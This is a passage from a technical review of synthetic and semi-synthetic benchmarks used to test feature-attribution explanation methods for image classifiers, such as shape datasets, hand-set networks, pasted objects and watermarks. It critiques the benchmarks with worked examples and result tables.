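$\Pi$ is the weighting by distance, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there are few nearby images. The researchers use the linear model's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the network. The method therefore gives $X_2$ no credit only if the network has cancelled the shared noise completely. With weights of $(1,-0.5)$ instead of $(1,-0.8)$, the covariances with the output are 1.6 and 0.3, so $X_2$ gets some credit. This credit is reasonable in an explanation of the network, since the output now varies with $X_2$, but it doesn't meet the association criterion.

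The paper illustrates the method with three features, $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and a label that is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The third feature is a suppressor, because the classifier can use it to remove $d$ from the other two:

$$f(x)=(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)=s_1s_2$$

At the point $(2,1,1)$ the gradient is $(2,1,-1)$, while PatternLocal should give values proportional to $(2,1,0)$. The paper presents a proof that the third value is zero for any weighting that depends only on distance. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving more weight to nearby points changes those covariances. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $d$ all have a variance of 1 and the weighting is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the values are about $(0.92,0.58,-0.17)$. The suppressor's importance falls from 50% of the first feature's to 18%. A wider weighting reduces it further, but makes the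 explanation less specific to the image.

On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods at explaining a perceptron in the exclusive-or and moved-and-rotated tasks, except that the edge filters matched or beat it on moved and rotated shapes with smoothed noise. The researchers ran 200 tuning trials per method for each dataset and kept the settings whose maps were closest to the true masks on validation images. This gave PatternLocal an advantage because it had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and the gradient, DeepLIFT and Guided Backprop had none.

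The researchers also tested it on brain scans with artificial lesions, where a convolutional network had to distinguish regular from irregular lesions. The table gives earth mover's distance (EMD) and mass error (1 minus mass accuracy). Lower is better for both. The last two columns include only values above 0.9 on each map's normalised scale.

| Method | EMD: whole map | Mass error: whole map | EMD: above 0.9 | Mass error: above 0.9 |
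|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 0.950 | 0.276 | 1.000 |

On whole maps, PatternLocal beat only LIME. When only the highest values were kept, it had the best EMD, but five other methods still had a lower mass error. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks doesn't fit these figures. The researchers attribute the whole-map result to the many segments of moderate importance, and argue that users usually look only at the strongest ones. They also warn that the method needs training images in which the same things appear in roughly the same places, which is realistic for brain scans but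 not for ordinary photographs.

Martin and Haufe's own method, cc-Shapley, changes how Shapley values use the other features. Instead of treating the values of some others as observed, it supposes that someone has set those features $S$ by an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(S)$, which cuts them off from their usual causes:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb E[Y\mid\mathrm{do}(S)]$$

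In the diabetes example, a glucose reading that someone has set by hand no longer depends on breakfast or on diabetes. Knowing about breakfast then gives no information about the disease, so breakfast's importance is zero. Breakfast still makes the glucose reading more informative, and the method attributes that gain to glucose.

The method requires a correct causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Martin and Haufe tested it on synthetic tables and protein measurements, but not on images, where the same pixel can show something different in every picture. The method also requires fitting two models for every feature paired with every set of other features, and there are far too many such sets with 4,096 pixels.

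cc-Shapley also explains the data instead of a particular network. Its formula contains the label $Y$ but no trained classifier, so two networks that had learned different rules from the same data would get the same explanation. The exclusive-or task shows how far this can go if each shape's sign counts as one feature. One generator could pick both signs at random and compute the class from them. Another could pick the class and the sign of the T at random, then choose the sign of the L to match. Both would produce the same images with the same labels, but cc-Shapley would give the two shapes equal importance in the first case and give the T none in the second.

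## Whether the network uses the shape it was meant to use

Most tests on drawn shapes assume that a network with near-perfect accuracy must be using the shape that determines the label. This assumption is sound if nothing else in the image predicts the label, but scoring explanation maps against a mask requires a stronger assumption.

### What accuracy proves

Suppose half the images show a circle and half a triangle, and everything else has the same distribution in both classes. Take each image and redraw it with the other shape, leaving the rest unchanged. If a network gives both versions the same answer, one of those answers is wrong. If it does so for a share $u$ of the pairs, its accuracy $a$ is at most $1-u/2$, so

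$$u\le 2(1-a).$$

Swapping the shape therefore changes the answer of a network with 99% accuracy in at least 98% of the pairs. This conclusion doesn't depend on any explanation method.

The test covers only swapping one whole shape for another. It doesn't show which part of the shape matters, or what would happen if someone erased the shape without replacing it. It also assumes that nothing else in the image predicts the label, which is false if the pixel count reveals the label.

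Similar reasoning limits how often the surroundings can change the network's answer. If two images contain the same shape in different surroundings, a network with 99% accuracy gives them different answers at most 2% of the time. But an attribution map usually explains the class score, and distractors and noise-cancelling background pixels can change that score without changing the answer.

### A part that is enough

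Different models can reach the same accuracy using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *AttributionLab* illustrates this with a network trained on only two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. After training, the researchers showed the network the central objects and the edge objects separately. It classified both edge objects correctly but only one of the two central objects, and they concluded that it had completely ignored the centre.

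Two test images can't show that the network ignores the centre. A network that gives each edge object five points and each central object one, and starts one class two points ahead, would produce these results while using the centre. Recording how far the scores moved would have distinguished this network from one that ignores the centre. The edge objects also differed in position, so the network may not have used their shape.

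If a network really did use only the edge object, Shapley values could still give the central object credit. This happens when the method fills in hidden parts from the visible ones, because the central object reveals which edge object is missing. If $f$ is the network's output and $m$ is its average output, the central object gets

$$\phi_{\text{centre}}=\tfrac12(f-m)+\tfrac12(f-f)=\tfrac12(f-m),$$

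which is half the total, although the network never uses it. A map that marked both objects equally would match a mask of both, while a correct map of the network would miss half of that mask.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, call this way of filling gaps "true to the data". They call the alternative "true to the model". It treats the hidden features as independent of the visible ones and would give the central object an attribution of zero. They recommend it for questions such as why a model led to a loan being refused.

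### Which features networks prefer

When several features predict the label equally well, which ones a network uses is not random. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied this with 100,000 drawn images, 100 for each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on selections in which two features always went together; for example, all triangles might be red and all red objects triangles. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to test how well the classifier could recover each feature.

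Colour was much easier to recover from trained networks than shape when both features predicted the label, and shape was easier to recover than texture. Shape was even harder to recover from some layers of AlexNet after training than before. The order was the same in untrained networks, so Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining a network before training to predict, with little computation, which features it will use.

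In a dataset of drawn shapes, a network's preference for colour over shape matters most when the mask covers only a small part of the shape. If every triangle is red and every circle blue, a network that uses colour can use any pixel inside the shape. A mask of the whole shape would still be roughly right, but a mask of only the corners or the outline would be wrong.

A feature can be recoverable from a network's activations even if the output doesn't depend on it. Hermann and Lampinen tested dependence more directly with 32-bit strings. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure the network's reliance on each feature, they tested it on data in which the other feature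 no longer predicted the label.

The network relied more on the easy feature than the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time, giving up accuracy for simplicity. There were only 256 training examples, and more data might have made the hard feature easier to learn. The linear classifier recovered the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, which confirms that a feature can be recoverable without the network using it.

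*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) is a follow-up that uses a similar set of ten colours, textures and shapes. It reports that how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on the feature's complexity and on when the network learned it. Strong representation is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's output depends on a feature.

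In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) placed geometric shapes and pictures of dinosaurs on photographs of textures. In the balanced version of the data, every combination of object and background was equally common. In the imbalanced version, some objects appeared more often with particular backgrounds. The table gives the average accuracy of a convolutional network and a transformer over five training runs, and the share of importance that three attribution methods assigned to the object.

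| Network and data | Test accuracy | Importance on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, balanced | 86% | 94–96% |
| Convolutional, imbalanced | 93% | 50–53% |
| Transformer, balanced | 82% | 68–71% |
| Transformer, imbalanced | 96% | 49–58% |

The networks were more accurate on average when they could use the background, but accuracy varied widely between runs. A tester who treated high accuracy as evidence that a network used the object would have trusted the wrong networks.

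The transformer's lower share on balanced data is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that transformers are less biased toward local patterns, but the maps could also be inaccurate. Putting the same object on other backgrounds and measuring how the score changes would help distinguish between these explanations.

### When the evidence is an absence

A network can tell circles from triangles with nothing but a circle detector. Let $d(x)$ be 1 if the image contains a circle and 0 otherwise, and let the class scores be

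$$f_{\text{circle}}(x)=d(x),\qquad f_{\text{triangle}}(x)=\tfrac12.$$

This network is always right, and replacing a triangle with a circle always changes its answer. Erasing the triangle doesn't change the answer, because the network also classifies a blank image as a triangle. The triangle therefore has no importance when measured by removal, and a map that left it blank would be correct by that measure. The same map would get the lowest possible score if it were compared with a mask of the triangle.

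Showing the network a blank background would expose this rule, but a blank image may be unlike anything in its training data. Adding a third class of images without a shape is a better precaution, because the network then has to distinguish a triangle from an empty background.

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) describe the same problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which is about graph neural networks. These networks classify graphs or the nodes in them. A typical test attaches a small pattern of nodes to a larger graph and takes the edges of the pattern as the correct explanation. The paper lists five pitfalls:

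- The network can treat one class as the default, as the circle detector does, and need no evidence for it.
- The graph can contain more evidence than the network needs, so the network uses only some of it.
- A trivial method, such as choosing the nearest nodes, can find the pattern without consulting the network.
- The network can be too poorly trained to have learned the pattern.
- The network's architecture can be unsuited to the intended rule, so that it reaches the label in another way.

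The trivial method makes a test too easy, and a null map would reveal that. The other four make a test unfair, because the test then penalises an explanation method for missing edges that the network doesn't use. High accuracy rules out the poorly trained network but not the other three.

### Testing every combination of objects

A tester can check much more than overall accuracy if the generator can draw every combination of objects. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) used 64×64-pixel black images with white objects in random places. Each image contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also contain a 10×10-pixel box, a 4×4-pixel box or both, which gives $3\times2\times2=12$ combinations.

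The researchers trained convolutional networks on seven labelling rules. In the two simple rules, a single object decides the label: the large box in one and the letter in the other. Of the five complex rules, one requires both boxes and four are conditional. Under one conditional rule, an image with the large box belongs to class 1 if it also contains the small box and to class 0 if it doesn't. An image without the large box belongs to class 0 if its letter is A and to class 1 if it is B.

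They then measured accuracy separately for each combination. Suppose a network trained on the rule that requires both boxes relied only on the small one. Its accuracy on images with the small box alone would be zero, even if such images were too rare to lower its overall accuracy much. The procedure therefore solves the problem of redundant objects, as long as the tester knows which objects to vary.

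Accuracy was 1.00 on every combination for the simple rules but fell as low as 0.90 on one combination for the complex rules, so the known answer is slightly less certain for those rules. The check also covers only answers and whole objects, so it can't show whether an irrelevant letter shifts the score or which part of a B the network uses to identify it.

Kim and colleagues applied 15 methods and variants to these networks. They counted a map as successful if more than half of its importance fell on the relevant objects. With simple rules, all methods except the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop reached this level on average. Adding irrelevant objects lowered the share of importance on the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects for both simple rules.

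With complex rules, the best methods (Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT) barely reached one half on average. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated Gradients marked almost every object whatever the rule was, so a user could not infer the rule from its maps. The researchers found the same drop with AlexNet and VGG16, which suggests that it was not caused by the larger network the complex rules needed.

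The results for simple rules depend partly on the design of the images. Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients automatically assign zero importance to black pixels, while the four weakest methods can assign importance to the background. The box sizes also affect the results. In an image with only the two boxes, a null map that marked all white pixels equally would put $100/116=86\%$ of its importance on the large box, so it would pass whenever that box decided the label.

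For conditional rules, the known answer can be too strict. Take an image with the large box and a B but no small box, under the conditional rule described above. It belongs to class 0, and Kim and colleagues count only the large box as relevant. Without that box, however, the B would put the image in class 1. Let $p$ be the class 1 score of an empty image, which the rule leaves undefined. The Shapley values for class 1 are

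$$\phi_B=\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12(0-0)=\tfrac{1-p}{2},\qquad \phi_{\text{box}}=\tfrac12(0-p)+\tfrac12(0-1)=-\tfrac{1+p}{2}.$$

If $p$ is one half, the letter gets a quarter of the total importance, ignoring signs. An explanation can legitimately give the letter some importance, because the box overrides evidence that the letter provides.

But the box gets at least half whatever $p$ is. Of the 15 methods, 13 had their lowest score for this rule on this combination, and most put more importance on the letter than on the box, which the strict mask can't explain.

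### Setting the weights by hand

Even when a network classifies every combination correctly, nobody knows how it recognises each object. A stronger remedy is to build the model as well as the data. Guidotti's seneca-img uses a program as the classifier, while *AttributionLab* uses a neural network with weights set by hand.

Its main network finds the most common colour among several patches. The basic unit recognises one whole number $N$:

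$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big),\qquad I_N(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, $I_{>i}$ is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. If $N=5$ and the input is 5, then $I_{>4}=1$ and $I_{>5}=0$, so the unit returns 1. If the input is 6, both are 1 and the unit returns 0. If it is 4, both are 0 and the unit again returns 0. Three such units recognise a colour, for example the orange with red 255, green 127 and blue 0:

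$$C(r,g,b)=\text{ReLU}\big(I_{255}(r)+I_{127}(g)+I_0(b)-2\big)$$

The network gives each pixel a value of 1 if it is one exact shade of orange and 0 if it is any other colour. Later layers add up these values over all pixels, so each orange pixel adds exactly 1 to the score for orange. The correct importance map gives all orange pixels the same importance and the background none. A final step turns the scores into probabilities, which makes pixels of rival colours count against orange. One of these networks has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

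A method passed if its F1 score against the correct map was at least 0.5. DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong. Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference input and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into segments. Grad-CAM passed when the researchers counted only positive importance and blurred the correct map to match Grad-CAM's coarse grid.

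Hand-set weights also let researchers add or remove a single behaviour. In one version of the network, any unfamiliar colour activates extra units with random connections, which imitates a trained network's unpredictable response to strange images. The researchers ranked explanation methods by a test that gradually inserts pixels, then compared this ranking with the one from the correct maps. The rank correlation was 0.02 with the extra units and 0.42 without them. For a deletion test, it was 0.47 with them and 0.61 without. This is direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort such tests. The insertion test must have other faults too, because its correlation was only 0.42 even without the extra units.

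The number unit shows how different such a network can be from a trained one. Between whole numbers, $I_5$ rises from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5 and falls back to 0 at 6. Each orange pixel is therefore at the tip of three such peaks, where the slope is undefined and the gradient depends on a software convention. Integrated Gradients has a related difficulty. The detector responds only over the last 1/362 of the straight line from the background colour (20, 20, 20) to orange, so a program that samples the line at 50 points can easily miss the response.

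### When inputs cancel each other

XAI-Units pairs small networks, whose weights are set by hand, with tables of data. Each pair tests one kind of behaviour, much as programmers test one function of a program at a time. In one pair, a switch $c$ cancels the effect of another input $x$. Lee and colleagues give the example of a normal temperature reading, which means little if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever.

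For an $x$ between 0 and 1, a single unit can do this:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x-10c)$$

If $x=0.8$, the output is 0.8 with the switch off ($c=0$) and 0 with it on ($c=1$). To define the correct attribution for $x=0.8$ and $c=1$, Lee and colleagues turn off the switch first and then set $x$ to zero:

$$A_c=y(0.8,1)-y(0.8,0)=-0.8,\qquad A_x=y(0.8,0)-y(0,0)=0.8$$

The gradient is zero here because $0.8-10$ is negative. Integrated Gradients also gives zero to both inputs, because the unit stays off all the way from $(0,0)$ to $(0.8,1)$. The Shapley values are 0.4 for $x$ and −0.4 for the switch. The mean squared error against the chosen answer is 0.64 for the zeros and 0.16 for the Shapley values.

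The chosen answer depends on the order of removal. If $x$ is removed first, the output stays at zero, so both attributions are zero and the gradient methods are exactly right. Lee and colleagues use this order instead for another of their pairs, in which a switch changes the weight of $x$ from $w^{(1)}$ to $w^{(2)}$. With weights of 1 and 0, that pair computes the same function as the cancelling one, yet its correct attributions are zero instead of ±0.8. Researchers who set the weights by hand know exactly what the network computes, but when inputs interact, they still have to choose how to divide the credit.

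The definition also gives the wrong value for absent features. Lee and colleagues include a pair in which an input of 0 changes the output, as a heart rate of zero would change a prediction about a patient. They say that a good method should give this input a non-zero value. But their printed formula measures importance by setting the input to 0, which changes nothing if it is already 0, so the formula gives the absent feature a value of zero, the error the test was meant to catch.

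### Hand-set and trained networks compared

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same tables, so we can see how far results from hand-set networks carry over. All the methods in the table below had errors close to zero when the network only computed a weighted sum. The table gives their mean squared errors on the two pairs with switches, averaged over five trials.

| Method | Cancelling: hand-set | Cancelling: trained | Changing weight: hand-set | Changing weight: trained |
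|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.089 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

The gradient methods' results on the hand-set networks did not predict their results on the trained ones. Integrated Gradients had about three times the error of Shapley value sampling on the hand-set cancelling network, but about the same error on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer of them switch off completely. On the pair with a changing weight, the gradient methods were perfect on the hand-set network but no longer ahead on the trained one.

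Shapley value sampling changed least. It uses only the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same Shapley values even if their weights differ. Gradient methods depend on how the network behaves between the inputs in the data, which the labels don't determine. Results on a hand-set network are therefore a more reliable guide to results on trained networks for perturbation methods than for gradient methods. The match isn't exact even for perturbation methods, partly because the trained networks made errors of their own.

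Hand-set networks are most useful when the correct answer is beyond dispute. In another pair from XAI-Units, some inputs add the same amount to every class score. This leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so they should get zero importance. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on these inputs with the default settings of Captum, a software library for explanation methods. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step, which DeepLIFT's inventors recommend for explaining class scores but Captum applied only to the probabilities. When the step was applied as recommended, the error was zero.

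*AttributionLab* uses a similar argument to defend hand-set networks: a single failure refutes the claim that a method works for every network of a certain kind, while a pass proves little. This is logically correct, but most users only need a method that works for trained networks, and both *AttributionLab* and XAI-Units acknowledge that hand-set networks may not represent those. A failure matters more if the hand-set network contains something that training also tends to produce, such as one input overriding another.

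In *BEAM*, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) extend the approach to vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. They report that explanation methods mark every instance of a concept even when only some of them contribute to the output. The methods also treat positive and negative contributions unequally, misrepresent non-linear relationships, and fail to show when an image belongs to a class because a feature is missing. The circle detector is such a case, because its answer for a triangle depends on there being no circle. Because Brandt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves, they can rule out that the network used some other clue.

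Other researchers have built transformers in which the known answer is an internal mechanism instead of a set of pixels. Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs written in a simple language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. Researchers then know which parts of the network carry out each step and can check whether an explanation method finds them. Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so they raise the same doubt as other hand-set networks. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reduces this difference by using gradient descent to train transformers to follow known programs. The training procedure swaps internal activations between inputs and penalises the network if its output doesn't change as the program's would.

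## From drawn shapes to photographs and large networks

People mostly use explanation methods on networks trained on photographs, medical scans or text, so a score on drawn shapes matters to them only if it helps predict how well the method works on those networks. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) argue that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones, though they accept that a method that does well on an artificial dataset may still give wrong maps for real images.

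This argument works only if the artificial test is easier in every respect that affects the method, and drawn shapes are sometimes harder. A class activation map with a 7×7 grid can't outline a 20-pixel triangle in a 224-pixel image, but it can roughly locate a dog that fills half a photograph. Drawn shapes can also make a method look too good. For example, black backgrounds give Input × Gradient an advantage it loses on photographs. Network size matters too, since Mamalakis and colleagues got noisier gradient maps from a deeper network.

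Whether a method that fails on drawn shapes will also fail on photographs depends on the cause of the failure. LRP's positive-only rule loses the signs of the pixels' contributions because of its formula, so it will do the same on photographs. A failure caused by small objects may disappear when the objects are larger. Researchers have also built semi-synthetic datasets, which are closer to ordinary use, by altering real images in a controlled way so that part of the correct explanation is known.

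### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim made their dataset, BAM, by cutting objects out of one collection of photographs and pasting them into scenes from another. BAM has ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each combination has 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000. Each object is a third to half the size of the scene and is placed at a random position. Yang and Kim left out scenes that already contained one of the ten kinds of object.

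One ResNet-50 network was trained to name the object and another to name the scene. Taking the objects out again lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. This removal is as clean as in FunnyBirds, because the original scene shows what was behind the object. The object therefore certainly matters more to the object network than to the scene network. How importance should be divided within the object is unknown.

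Yang and Kim used three scores:

- The model contrast score is the object's average importance for the object network minus its average importance for the scene network.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the pasted object less importance than the piece of scene behind it.
- The input independence rate uses a picture of a dog that the researchers adjusted until adding it to a scene left the network's output almost unchanged. The rate is the share of images in which adding the dog changes the importance of that area by less than 10%.

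Grad-CAM did well on all three scores. The plain gradient did well on the two rates but had a low contrast score. Most other methods gave the adjusted dog much more importance than the area had before, in over 80% of images.

The input independence rate is a weak test because a map that never changes would get a perfect result. Random noise would also do well, since its average over thousands of pixels is nearly constant. The gradient's good result may partly reflect how diffuse its maps are. Also, although the adjusted dog leaves the total output unchanged, some of its pixels may raise the output while others lower it, and Yang and Kim counted only positive importance. The model contrast score is more convincing because both networks receive the same image, so highlighting the dog just because it is conspicuous doesn't improve a method's score.

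In a further experiment, the researchers trained ten scene networks on data in which a dog always appeared in bamboo forests and also in zero to nine of the other kinds of scene. The more kinds of scene contain a dog, the less the dog helps identify the scene. When up to six of the ten kinds had a dog, removing it from bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points. With seven or more, removing it changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Among the attribution maps, Grad-CAM's contrast scores followed these losses most closely. But the losses fall into two groups instead of shrinking gradually, so the experiment mainly tests whether a method can distinguish a network that relies on the dog from one that doesn't.

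### A digit beside an uninformative block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks of 28×28 pixels in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square crossed by diagonals. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square changed almost none of their predictions, yet the gradient highlighted both blocks.

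Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. When they put the digit at the top of every image, the gradient highlighted only the digit. The same happened on the original dataset when they used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes designed to mislead it.

They illustrate leakage with a simpler dataset. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, and all the others are zero. The function

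$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, although four of them are empty. Shah and colleagues prove that the same can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer. For a version of this data with a little noise, one of the networks that separate the classes by the widest possible margin has equally large gradients everywhere the signal can occur.

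The gradient describes $f$ correctly, since changing any of the five numbers would change the score, but it does not show where the evidence is in this input. Input × Gradient does, assigning $+1$ or $-1$ to the signal and zero to everything else. This works because the empty positions are zero, whereas the uninformative block in BlockMNIST contains drawn lines, so its pixels are not all zero.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on four collections of real images. For each collection, they trained new networks on images that kept only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only the $k$% with the smallest. The score is the difference in accuracy:

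$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=a_{\text{largest}}(k)-a_{\text{smallest}}(k)$$

A random ranking of pixels should score zero. For ordinary networks, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers and no better than random on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when the images kept less than 40% of their pixels, so the pixels with small gradients were more useful than those with large ones. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets.

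Adversarial training improved the gradient on both BlockMNIST and real images, which is fairly direct evidence that a result on an artificial dataset can carry over to real images. This evidence concerns one method, so it doesn't show that a ranking of several methods would carry over. The retrained networks may also have learned from the pattern of removed pixels, which depends on the original network's predictions. The ordinary networks gave three different results on four collections of real images, so even a result on one collection of real images may not hold on another.

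### Photographs with reassigned labels

A network does not have to use an object pasted into a photograph or a watermark added to one. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. Its creators had treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this dataset, and it was accurate when given the animal alone, the background alone or both.

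They solve this by making the original content of the photographs less useful for predicting the label. They keep each label with probability $r$ and switch it to the other class otherwise, so a network that uses only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. They then alter the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image in one class. With $r=0.5$, the new label is independent of the bird in the photograph, and a network can predict it only from the watermark.

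Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each bird species from Flickr and trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar species. They altered photographs by adding a watermark or noise, blurring them, or changing their brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks scored above 95% on the test images. With 200 test images, the chance of a network doing this well by guessing is less than one in $10^{43}$, so these networks must have used the alteration.

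The mask covers the watermark's location in both classes, even in images without a watermark, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. This solves the problem of the missing cross, as long as the tester knows where the watermark would have been.

The researchers expected nearly all the importance to fall inside the mask. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the importance inside masks that covered 40% of the image. A uniform map would have scored 40%. The methods often found a watermark when it was present, but when it was absent they missed the place where it would have been.

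Requiring nearly 100% is reasonable for a watermark but less so for a change in brightness. A network may have to compare part of a photograph with the rest to detect that it is unusually bright. Pixels outside the mask would then be suppressor variables, so a correct map of the network could include them.

Zhou and colleagues also varied $r$ from 0.5 to 1. For a network with perfect accuracy, they used Shapley values to calculate that the altered area should receive at least

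$$1.5-r$$

of the importance. At $r=0.8$, this is 70%. Only SHAP on watermarks clearly followed the expected decline as $r$ increased. The gradient did so only for images that contained the watermark.

The formula fails at $r=1$, where it still requires 50%. All the original labels are then correct, so a network could recognise the birds and ignore the watermark. When $r$ is below 1, some birds have the wrong label, and a network must follow the watermark whenever it conflicts with the bird to reach perfect accuracy.

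### A conspicuous watermark

An explanation method may highlight a watermark because the network uses it or because the watermark stands out. Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In another, half the images of each animal had it, and in a third, none did.

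Networks trained on the uneven version used the watermark. Their area under the curve (the chance that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat) was 0.92 on test images with the same uneven watermarking, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test image.

Clark and colleagues then divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. They compared the same test images with and without a watermark, using Deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. All five gave the area much more importance when the watermark was present, even for networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had depended on the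 class in training explained at most 3%.

Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may still be correct. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the test images had a watermark, so the unfamiliar watermark affected them. Networks trained on the balanced version may have used the watermark to infer what it covered. Comparing each image's score with and without the watermark would show how much of the importance was correct.

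But this explanation does not easily account for all the results. The maps resembled the output of an edge filter, and the watermark received much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. Changing the encoding keeps the content of the picture the same but changes which pixels are close to zero, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference input tends to ignore those pixels.

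This weakens the evidence from any test in which a method passes by finding a watermark. SHAP's result in Zhou and colleagues' study is less affected, because the importance it gave to the watermark rose as the network became more accurate during training. If SHAP had highlighted the watermark only because it was conspicuous, that importance should have stayed about the same throughout. A stronger control would be to run the method on the same images with a second network that had no reason to use the watermark, as BAM's model contrast score does with objects.

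### Grids of photographs and lesions in brain scans

Another approach leaves the photographs intact and arranges several in a grid, usually 2×2. Focus, by Arias-Duart and others, measures the share of the importance that falls on photographs of the class being explained, according to the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. The grid pointing game, by Böhle and others, works similarly with photographs from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Fresz and others extended Focus to negative importance, so a method can also get credit for marking evidence against the class.

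A tester can make such grids from any labelled collection of photographs, and Focus doesn't require retraining the network. The tester knows where each photograph is in the grid but not which of its pixels matter, so a map that marks only the grass behind a dog scores 100% if it stays within the dog's photograph. In a 2×2 grid, a uniform map scores 25% if one photograph shows the class and 50% if two do.

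It is also uncertain whether the network ignores the other photographs. A picture labelled "cat" may contain a ball that counts as evidence for "dog", and a network trained on single photographs may respond unpredictably to a grid. Rao and others dealt with the first problem by modifying the networks so that the classes in a grid could not influence one another's predictions. This makes it more certain that the other photographs are ignored, but only in the modified network.

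Artificial lesions in brain scans, which Oliveira and others used in 2024, are closer to a real application. In the scans used to test PatternLocal, the researchers knew where the lesions were but did not control the surrounding tissue. A network needs this tissue to detect a lesion's outline, but could also use it as a suppressor variable. Integrated Gradients assigned about 11% of the total importance to the lesions, which is good only if the lesions cover much less than 11% of the scan.

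### Sixteen proposals and no agreed winner

The sixteen proposals in the review together tested 32 explanation methods, and their results differ on which is best. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that these tests, which were meant to resolve the disagreement problem, have reproduced it. They also note that some methods did not rank best in any study, and suggest that these may be unreliable.

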